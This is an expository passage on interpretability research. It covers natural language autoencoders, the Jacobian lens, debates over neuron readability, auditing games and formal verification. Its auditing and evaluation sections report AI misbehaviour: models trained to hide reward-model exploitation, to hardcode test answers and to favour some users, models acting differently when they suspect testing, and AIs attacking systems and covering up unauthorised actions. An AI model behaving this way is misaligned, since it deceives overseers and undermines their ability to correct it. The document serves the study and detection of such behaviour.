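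An attribution graph also covers just one prompt. To make a single diagram for all prompts, researchers can calculate the connection between any two features directly from the model's weights, but many of these connections seem to do nothing. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, recall that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connected pairs of features were never active together in millions of tokens. They explain this as another effect of superposition. When features share a limited space, their connections overlap, including those between unrelated features. They trained a one-layer model to study the useful and accidental connections separately.

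### Turning activations into prose

The natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced describes an activation vector in ordinary sentences. It consists of two networks, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation vector in place of one token of its prompt and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor, which keeps only the early layers of the model, receives those passages and tries to recover the vector. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the average error

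$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $h$ is the vector, $z$ is the verbaliser's text and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's answer. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training makes the descriptions that led to better reconstructions more likely.

This loss does not require the text to be true or even readable, and in some early experiments the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both networks on summaries, written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model might be processing at that point in a text. After this stage, the reconstructions account for 30–40% of the variation in the vectors, and joint training raises the figure to 60–80%. To check whether the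 two networks were using a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The method helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. Descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. A probe for "the user is Russian" might also have detected how the model was treating the user, but someone would have had to think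 of building it.

Researchers can also edit a description to test it. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", descriptions of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse and made related changes, such as carrots to cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet in "mouse" or "house".

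Adding a vector made from text about a mouse might only make the word "mouse" more likely, so another experiment used an edit that didn't name the answer. The model's instructions implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and it gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd answers more common. However, the model's original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

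The descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and statements that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. These findings come from statements about the text, which researchers can check by reading it. They most want statements about the model's unspoken reasoning, which they cannot check this way.

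The method also takes a lot of computation. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation vector, so describing every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), also from Anthropic, presents the Jacobian lens, a method that takes less compute and doesn't need a second model. It turns an activation vector into a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model produce, immediately or later in the text.

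A language model's last step multiplies its final vector by a fixed matrix $W_U$, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, applies this matrix directly to vectors from earlier layers. It often gives nonsense for the early layers, because they represent information differently from the last one. The Jacobian lens first translates the vector using a matrix of slopes:

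$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The derivative measures how a small change at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ would affect the final vector at the same token or a later one, $t'$. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. TCAV also uses derivatives, but it measures how sensitive one of the network's outputs is to a concept that a person chooses. The Jacobian lens uses the model's whole vocabulary as its list of concepts.

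When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the model only counted. But in the middle layers, the lens ranked words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" near the top of its lists. As the count went on, "halfway" and "done" also appeared in the lists, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses what the lens finds. When they suppressed the activity the lens can read, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning. *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the paper, describes an intervention that interfered with the model's ability to report that a text was in Spanish and to reason about it, but not with its automatic processing of Spanish. So a model can use information that doesn't appear in the lens.

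The lens gives mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. Each entry in its list is a single token, so the lens can miss concepts that take several tokens to name. Averaging also causes problems because slopes at some positions are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, address this by grouping similar activations, calculating a separate matrix for each group and giving little weight to groups that produce poor results. In their tests, this version more reliably showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

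### Are the neurons readable after all?

Sparse autoencoders became popular largely because individual neurons seemed unreadable. In 2023, a project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. In an Anthropic study of a small model the same year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Superposition, in which a network represents many more features than it has neurons, explains these results well. Most neurons must then take part in several features, and a person has to separate the features before interpreting them.

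Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026. His view carries some weight because he started the OpenAI project and helped find the circuit in InceptionV1 that first made superposition seem necessary. He now blames InceptionV1's untidy last layer on faults in the network's design and on weak tools. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with more modern design features, and 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

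Cammarata argues that in language models, a neuron's apparently unrelated meanings usually develop from one another during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

Cammarata's best-known figures are for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Its neurons can have positive or negative activations, and he counts each sign separately as a "pole". In preliminary audits, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on how weak an activation has to be before an auditor ignores it. One neuron activates strongly on text about the Titanic and more weakly on topics such as other voyages and steam engines, so an auditor who includes the weaker activations may find several jobs instead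 of one. The figures also depend on whether auditors count the same idiom in two languages as one thing or two. Cammarata discusses these choices and warns against treating the percentages as precise.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more exact measurements, but of a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so an auditor who ignores weak activations probably misses little that matters on ordinary text.

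Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's functions by tracing which earlier neurons activated it and how later ones used its output, then grouping similar cases. Most neurons had either one group or one that was far more important than the rest. The researchers also had AI agents write descriptions of the neurons, then tested the descriptions. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random passages with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because most random passages have nothing to do with the neuron's subject. The descriptions also helped agents write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is better evidence that the descriptions are accurate.

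In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron adds to the residual stream, which is always the same vector multiplied by the neuron's activation. They used the Jacobian lens to translate these vectors into words, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

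One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. This neuron has two unrelated meanings if judged by what activates it, but one if judged by what it adds. The 1% figure therefore doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because the two studies counted different things. The lens also works with single tokens, and a token such as "John" can have several meanings.

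*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that much of this dispute comes from using one word for several standards. A neuron might respond to a coherent set of inputs, have a short description or play a single causal role, and it can meet one of these standards but not another. The paper considers only two standards essential: the neuron must correspond to a single variable that matters in the model's computation, and dividing it further must not improve the explanation. By these standards, the tracing by Tigges and colleagues is more relevant than a list of passages that activate a neuron.

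inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B holds more widely. It does so only in part. One of that model's experts processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it untouched. Counting that expert as well, the share of active neurons that they kept rises from about 8% to 18%. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. The table gives the results for the four families of models without experts.

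| Family | Sizes compared (number of weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to choose a token, but a larger number in total. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a clear meaning, a complete account of how it chose one token could involve 286,000 neurons. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% figure, and doing so would require people or models to label the neurons.

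The neurons could also be readable even if superposition is common elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that compressing information is more necessary in the residual stream than in the neurons, and that superposition in both would cause too much interference. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons even if the connections between them are as hard to read as Turner and colleagues suggest.

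All these results also depend on the text researchers run through the model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's descriptions would hold for gibberish, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and new patterns introduced in the prompt. A neuron with one function on ordinary text might have another on such inputs, and understanding unusual behaviour is one of the main reasons for looking inside a model.

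Neurons can be useful even if researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a clean one. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons based on what activated them and what they added, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

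## Tests of whether the interpretations are right

An interpretation of a network is also a hypothesis, usually drawn from examples. A label for a neuron may fit the passages that activate it most strongly and still be wrong. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that such passages can mislead in BERT, a language model from Google. The top sentences for a single neuron seemed to share a clear theme in one collection of text and a different theme in another.

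Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare an explanation that fits the observations it was based on to a model that does well on its training data. The explanation may still fail on new observations, and they warn that some plausible explanations are entirely made up. Explanations can be wrong even when the task is simple. For example, accounts of how small networks combine permutations contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong.

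### Networks that have learned nothing

An easy check is to run an interpretation method on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so if the method still gives a convincing explanation, the explanation must come from something other than learned concepts.

Adebayo and colleagues made this check well known in 2018 by applying it to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's answer. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the last layer, and redrew the map after each step. With some methods, the map soon turned to noise, as it should. With others, including the popular method guided backpropagation, the map still outlined the object long after the classifier had stopped recognising anything. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector,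 a program that finds outlines without any classifier. Such a map of a chest X-ray would show a doctor where the ribs are without explaining why the network suspected pneumonia.

In 2025 Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia, a family of open language models, and on the activations of copies with random weights. Then they had a language model label the autoencoders' features and tested how well the labels predicted which new passages would activate each feature. The scores were similar for trained and random networks, in models with 70 million to about 7 billion weights.

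An autoencoder can find a feature for the word "Tuesday" even in a random network, because the network starts from the same vector each time the word appears, and its layers scramble that vector without erasing it. The feature's label will be accurate, but it describes the text and not anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues saw signs that the trained networks had more abstract features, a difference the usual score doesn't measure.

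So a high score for labels, such as the 95% accuracy of the neuron descriptions in the previous section, is weak evidence that a method has found something the model learned. Tigges and colleagues used random directions as a baseline elsewhere in their study, but that is a different check, because a random direction in a trained network still carries some of what the network learned.

### Changing the supposed cause

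If an explanation names a cause, researchers can change the cause and see whether the behaviour changes too. The ablations in the study of modular addition did this, as did the edit that turned a rabbit into a mouse. Sometimes changing the input is enough. One of the English messages that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian mentioned vodka, so that word was an obvious possible cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced it with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. This supports the natural language autoencoder's descriptions, which had mentioned Russian before the model reached that word.

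A harder case is evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Researchers can't observe this suspicion directly, but they can make changes that should raise or lower it and check whether the descriptions of the model's activations change accordingly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, and in fewer than 1% of real conversations on Claude's website. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model towards the idea of being tested, the descriptions mentioned it more often in all six tests they tried. Steering in the opposite direction made such mentions rarer. The researchers also rewrote eleven tests to look more realistic, and the rate of mentions fell or stayed the same in every one, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

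This evidence shows that the readings move in the right direction, but not that 26% is the right number. The researchers described only 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any of those descriptions mentioned a test. On one test, where the model has a chance to blackmail an engineer, this procedure found suspicion less often than the model openly stated it in its answers, apparently because the sample missed the relevant sentences.

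Interventions have also had a practical use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used one in its alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but largely because the model could tell it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

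The 8% figure may be closer to how the model would really behave, or subtracting the vector may itself have caused some of the bad behaviour. Nanda, Engels and colleagues call telling which is true a core difficulty of such work. The second possibility is realistic, because when Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, steered models with a vector meant to make them more honest, the models often confessed to misalignment they did not have.

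Removing a part of a network, called ablation, can also make that part look unimportant when it isn't. Other parts sometimes compensate for the missing one, which researchers call self-repair, so the network's output may stay the same even if the removed part had helped produce it before.

### Contests with simpler methods

Another test is whether an interpretation helps with a task people want done, and does so better than a simpler method. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team judged them mostly by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few features, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says nobody knew how to interpret that measure. Lower error was better, but it was unclear how low it had to be for the features to be useful.

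The team then tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. One prediction was that a classifier built from a few readable features would stay more accurate under distribution shift than an ordinary linear probe, because it would be less likely to rely on a shortcut. The team's results, published in March 2025, showed the opposite. The ordinary probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even in new kinds of prompt. A probe limited to about 20 of the autoencoder's features did well on prompts like those in its training data but clearly worse on the new ones. The autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means making a model lose some piece of knowledge. For Sonnet 4.5, the best way to reduce evaluation awareness was to use a vector computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts, rather than sparse autoencoders.

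The team still considers autoencoders a powerful tool for finding things nobody thought to look for, but argues that researchers who already know which concept they want do better to collect examples of it and train a probe.

Individual neurons are usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but the gap has been smaller for steering. Shone and Dunlap steered models with the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream. This worked about as well as trained methods, even though it needed no labels or extra training.

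Shone and Dunlap also looked at models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and looking at the neurons helps show how they hide it. The models do score lower on questions about the subject, which is the usual sign of success, but a lower score doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed or only hidden.

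An interpretation can be true even if another method performs better on a practical task. A perfectly accurate account of a circuit might not help detect harmful requests, and the steering vector that worked on Sonnet 4.5 explains almost nothing about the model. These comparisons are better evidence of which tool to use than of which explanation is true.

### Looking for a fault that somebody planted

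Researchers can directly check an explanation of a model only if they already know the correct one. In an auditing game, one group trains a fault into a model, and others try to find it without being told what it is.

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025, with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained the model on invented documents about a research paper that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, for example, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide this. The model also began to act on the other five, which suggests that it had learned something like a general rule to do whatever reward models score highly, rather than 47 separate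 habits.

Four teams then investigated the model. Three of them found the hidden objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed. The successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, and with only four teams it is hard to say which advantage mattered. The same people also can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

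Later versions use AI agents as auditors, because an agent can start afresh as often as researchers like. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same kind of model to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original game. To win, the agent had to discover why the model behaved oddly, not just notice that it added chocolate to recipes. Without access to the training data, agents won 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for something like a recipe, saw chocolate in it, and then read descriptions of the model's activations, which mentioned "known reward model biases".

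Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, with or without the training data. They had features for particular biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected those biases. The natural language autoencoder didn't help the agents find more of the odd habits either, but it did help them link a habit to its cause.

There are two reasons not to make too much of the 12–15%. The researchers trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work on this model had already located the relevant feature. An autoencoder at a later layer never mentioned reward models, and somebody auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to pick. The agents also had a much easier route when they could search the first-stage training data and nothing else. They often typed in "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once, and in that setting the autoencoder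 brought no benefit. (Agents that could search *all* the training data did worse than these, because they assumed that the fault came from the later stages and looked there.)

A single planted fault is also a small sample. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

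An agent that could only chat with the model succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. With this tool, a helper model writes many opening passages, and the model being tested continues them as plain text rather than as a conversation. A similar tool makes the tested model write the *user's* messages. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When it had to write as the user, it kept inventing people who worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs. None of the tools that read or alter activations helped the agent find that behaviour.

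Those internal tools helped with some models and hindered with others. The table shows the average effect of five of the tools, compared with chat alone.

| How the model learned its behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | Imitating answers that reveal nothing | +6.7 points |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | Imitating answers that reveal nothing | Almost none |
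| Documents describing the behaviour | The same, plus a penalty for confessions | −3.5 points |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | The same, plus a penalty for confessions | −3.8 points |

Extra information can make an auditor worse, because a tool takes up attention and a noisy one leads the agent to investigate things that aren't there. The honesty vector, which produced false confessions, cut the success rate to 22.3%. Some failures were due to the agent rather than the tool. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

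The autoencoder helped in some cases. With one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, it raised the agent's record from 1 win in 16 to 8 in 16, though two of the tools that need no access to the models' internals reached 15.

This benchmark did not test natural language autoencoders, so its results don't contradict those of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. It did test a close relative, the activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The activation oracle was one of the two best internal tools, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that tools like it have not yet clearly helped auditing agents.

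More training doesn't necessarily fix the problem. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the descriptions could reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint had misled a model, or expose a model that had silently made something up. Performance improved on every test early in the autoencoder's training but later got worse on some. Training rewards descriptions that let the second network rebuild the activation, but past some point those descriptions evidently don't always tell an auditor what they need to know. Bazzani and Mossing also got better results by letting the autoencoder use several layers and positions at once, which may make the choice of layer less critical.

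### From planted faults to unplanned ones

A planted fault is valuable because researchers can see when an answer is wrong. This let Sheshadri and colleagues compare tools over almost 900 runs each and find that an honesty vector does more harm than good. Reading plausible feature labels would not have revealed this.

It is much less clear what the success rates mean for other models. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Every group covered the same 14 behaviours, and the training method alone made the difference. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise finds that how interpretable such a model is depends strongly on how it was trained. Nobody knows which training method, if any, produces faults like those that arise by accident in models trained at full scale.

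The rate at which investigators find planted faults is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate for accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of what a model represents, so a fault that developed gradually over the whole of training could be harder to find. But they also trained their models not to confess, and an accidental fault might come with no such concealment, which could make it easier to find.

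The benchmark also doesn't measure how often these tools would raise a false alarm about a sound model. The agents knew there was something to find and had ten guesses, whereas a real auditor has to consider that the model may be fine. Llama also has quirks that nobody planted, and an agent that correctly reported one would get no credit.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also calls it unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. It instead gives an agent an interpretability tool and tests whether the agent gets better at predicting the results of experiments on a model's ordinary behaviour. This test needs no planted behaviour because running the experiment gives the right answer.

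Researchers can also confirm an interpretation of an unplanned fault afterwards, as they did when they found the suspected translation errors in Claude Opus 4.6's training data. This is about as good as evidence gets for a single case, but it can't give a success rate, because nobody can count the faults the same method has missed.

### What researchers now aim for

Many researchers still want to reverse-engineer networks completely, because a complete account would cover behaviour that no auditor had thought to ask about. At about the end of 2025, Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimated that the equivalent of 100–200 full-time people were working on this. Cammarata now argues that the goal is closer than the field believed. If neurons can be read directly, researchers can study the network itself instead of an autoencoder's approximation of it, and AI agents can run the many experiments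 needed.

Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from this goal over the previous year. The change is striking because Neel Nanda, who leads the team, was also the lead author of the study that showed how a small network adds. He and his colleagues were disappointed by the field's progress, including their own. They cited superposition, self-repair and the errors that autoencoders still make. They also noted that recent models reason at length and use tools many times, which existing methods handle badly. Partial understanding had already proved useful, as with Sonnet 4.5.

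The "pragmatic" approach is to choose a task with a measurable result, such as extracting a planted objective, and try the simplest methods on it first. Its proponents don't want ambitious work to stop, but they think it should face the same tests. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30–60 people were working on this approach full-time.

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. The first reader's objection has some force against asking every project for a practical benefit within ten years, but less against asking for a test. Nanda and his co-authors count any prediction that could turn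 out false as a suitable task, and curious scientists also need such predictions.

Cammarata's later essay disputes one of the obstacles on their list, superposition, but the others remain. By the team's own standard, the better argument for neurons is that steering models with them works about as well as steering with trained methods.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic. The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to supervise it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than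 that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The other main reason is that there are now real incidents to investigate. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Finding out why often requires knowing what the model was representing when it acted, which its written output may not show. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

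## How written software is verified, and what a trained network lacks

Engineers can formally verify some written software, which gives stronger evidence than tests or audits. They write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and prove mathematically that the program meets it on every input the proof covers. A machine checks each step. The proof is much easier to build if people can reason about each part of the program separately. A trained network usually has no full specification and no parts that people can reason about separately.

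### A proof about three lines of code

This function returns the larger of two numbers:

```
def larger(a, b):
    if a >= b: return a
    return b
```

Its specification consists of a precondition, which must be true when the function starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it finishes. Here the precondition is that $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers. If $r$ is the result, the postcondition is

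$$r \ge a \quad\text{and}\quad r \ge b \quad\text{and}\quad (r = a \ \text{ or } \ r = b)$$

The proof follows the two paths through the code. If the test `a >= b` succeeds, the function returns $a$, so $r \ge b$, and the other conditions are trivial. If the test fails, then $a < b$ and the function returns $b$, so $r \ge a$, and the other conditions are again trivial. There are no other paths, so the postcondition holds for every pair of whole numbers, even if nobody has ever run the function.

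Without the last condition, a function that returned $|a| + |b|$ would also meet the specification. The precondition is needed because computer arithmetic with decimals includes a special value called NaN ("not a number"), for results such as 0 divided by 0, and every "greater or equal" comparison with NaN is false. Given 3 and NaN, the function takes the second path and returns NaN, which does not count as at least 3.

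Proofs of larger programs build on proofs of their parts. A programmer can find the largest of three numbers with `larger(larger(a, b), c)`. By the postcondition, the inner result $m$ is either $a$ or $b$ and is at least as large as both. The final result is either $m$ or $c$ and is at least as large as both, so it is the largest of the three. This argument uses only the function's contract, meaning its precondition and postcondition. If somebody rewrote the function's three lines, the proof would still hold as long as the new version met the contract.

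Verifying a loop requires an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. If a loop searches a list for its largest number, the invariant is that the current best is the largest number seen so far. Large programs need many invariants, and finding them used to take experts a long time.

Engineers usually write such proofs in a proof assistant like Lean or Rocq. A small program at its core accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

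### From seL4 to 123 libraries

The best-known proof about software from before language models covers seL4, the core of an operating system. It shows that about 8,700 lines of C behave exactly as specified for every input (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about two lines of C per person per working day.

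Language models have made proofs far cheaper. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs that Claude wrote about 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from fuzz tests, which these libraries already had. In a fuzz test, a short piece of code called an entry point passes a string of bytes to the library. A program runs it on a huge number of random or slightly altered strings and watches for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of each test into a theorem:

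$$\text{for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally}$$

To exit normally, the program must not crash, misuse memory or fail any check its programmers wrote into it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. OpenNET's Russian report, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), says the proofs total about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions.

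The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, while the number of possible pictures for the X-ray networks described earlier has only about 120,000. So the number of inputs isn't what prevents engineers from proving that a network recognises pneumonia.

The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, since nobody can prove a false theorem. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Claude wrote fixes for bugs it found, and any proof that depended on a fix applies only to the repaired code.

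The theorems also apply only to programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, that run on a single thread with a fixed amount of memory and interact with a mathematical model of Linux. They don't cover faulty hardware or libraries that load while a program runs. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model, and code compiled for them needs its own proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what may be the first published proof to cover an entire Linux process running an x86 program.

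Most of Claude's proofs establish less than the seL4 proof, which covers everything in a detailed specification. They show only the absence of crashes and similar errors, and a library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. But Claude also proved that the Linux implementation of the zlib compression format follows its published standard, and other AI systems have proved equally demanding properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's agents to prove security properties of the compiled code behind the Signal messaging protocol.

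### Specifications are hard to get right

The Signal proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor behaves. The proof assistant can check the proofs, but not whether those specifications and definitions match what people meant.

People often write incorrect specifications even for short programs. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks, each with an English description and a formal specification that a person wrote. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited it with three AI agents in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of the tasks. Many of these specifications were too permissive, as a postcondition for `larger` would be without its last condition. The benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. Another 13 tasks had ambiguous English descriptions.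 An earlier check with automatically generated tests had flagged only 18 tasks.

Finding proofs was a smaller problem. The best agent wrote a program and proved that it met the specification for 92.3% of the tasks that had a sound specification.

Language models also write faulty specifications. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells formal verification, describe a test in which a model had to translate into Lean the deliberately wrong claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. (The right answer is 45.) The model declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the theorem applies to no actual case, and Lean accepts a proof of it. The proof contains no mistake, but anyone who saw only that it had passed would be badly misled.

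A proof can also be about the wrong program. In another of Tolmach and Klaus's examples, a model wrote a formal description of ZooKeeper, a system that coordinates groups of servers. The real code overwrites a server's old vote when a new one arrives, but the description kept both. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a formal description by fixed rules, so that engineers can check the rules once. Proofs about compiled code, like those for Signal, avoid much of this problem because they start from the instructions that the processor runs.

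### No formula for a pedestrian

A natural postcondition for a pedestrian detector is that it returns yes exactly when the picture contains a pedestrian. Nobody can write "contains a pedestrian" as a formula over pixels. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and most of them may change if the camera turns slightly. The formula would have to include a child in a costume and a person half hidden behind a van, but exclude posters and statues of people. People may disagree even about whether the English word "pedestrian" covers someone on a scooter.

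A specification can be far simpler than the program it describes, so the network's complexity isn't the obstacle to writing one. For example, "The program exits normally" is a short statement, although each proof of it takes hundreds of thousands of lines.

Turning tests into theorems doesn't help with a trained network either. Anthropic and Theorem could replace "the inputs we tried" with "every input under 64 MB" because every fuzz test has the same expected outcome. But in a test set of street scenes, a person has given each picture its own label, so a picture outside the set has no label to put in the theorem.

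Like trained networks, most written software has no complete specification, but engineers still prove useful things about it. They can also prove some properties of networks, such as that slight changes to a given picture never change the answer. A detector that always answers "no" has this property too, so proving it doesn't show that a detector is accurate. Some researchers hope to specify an AI system's effects on the world instead, an approach called guaranteed safe AI, but others doubt that anyone can write such specifications.

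### Parts without contracts

Even with a perfect specification, an engineer would still have to prove that a network meets it. The proof about three numbers was short because `larger` has a contract. But training doesn't require a unit in the middle of a network to do any definable job. In the networks that learned modular addition, each unit gave a noisy signal, and the errors cancelled only when the network added many signals together. A contract for one such unit would have to include the others, so an engineer couldn't reason about it separately.

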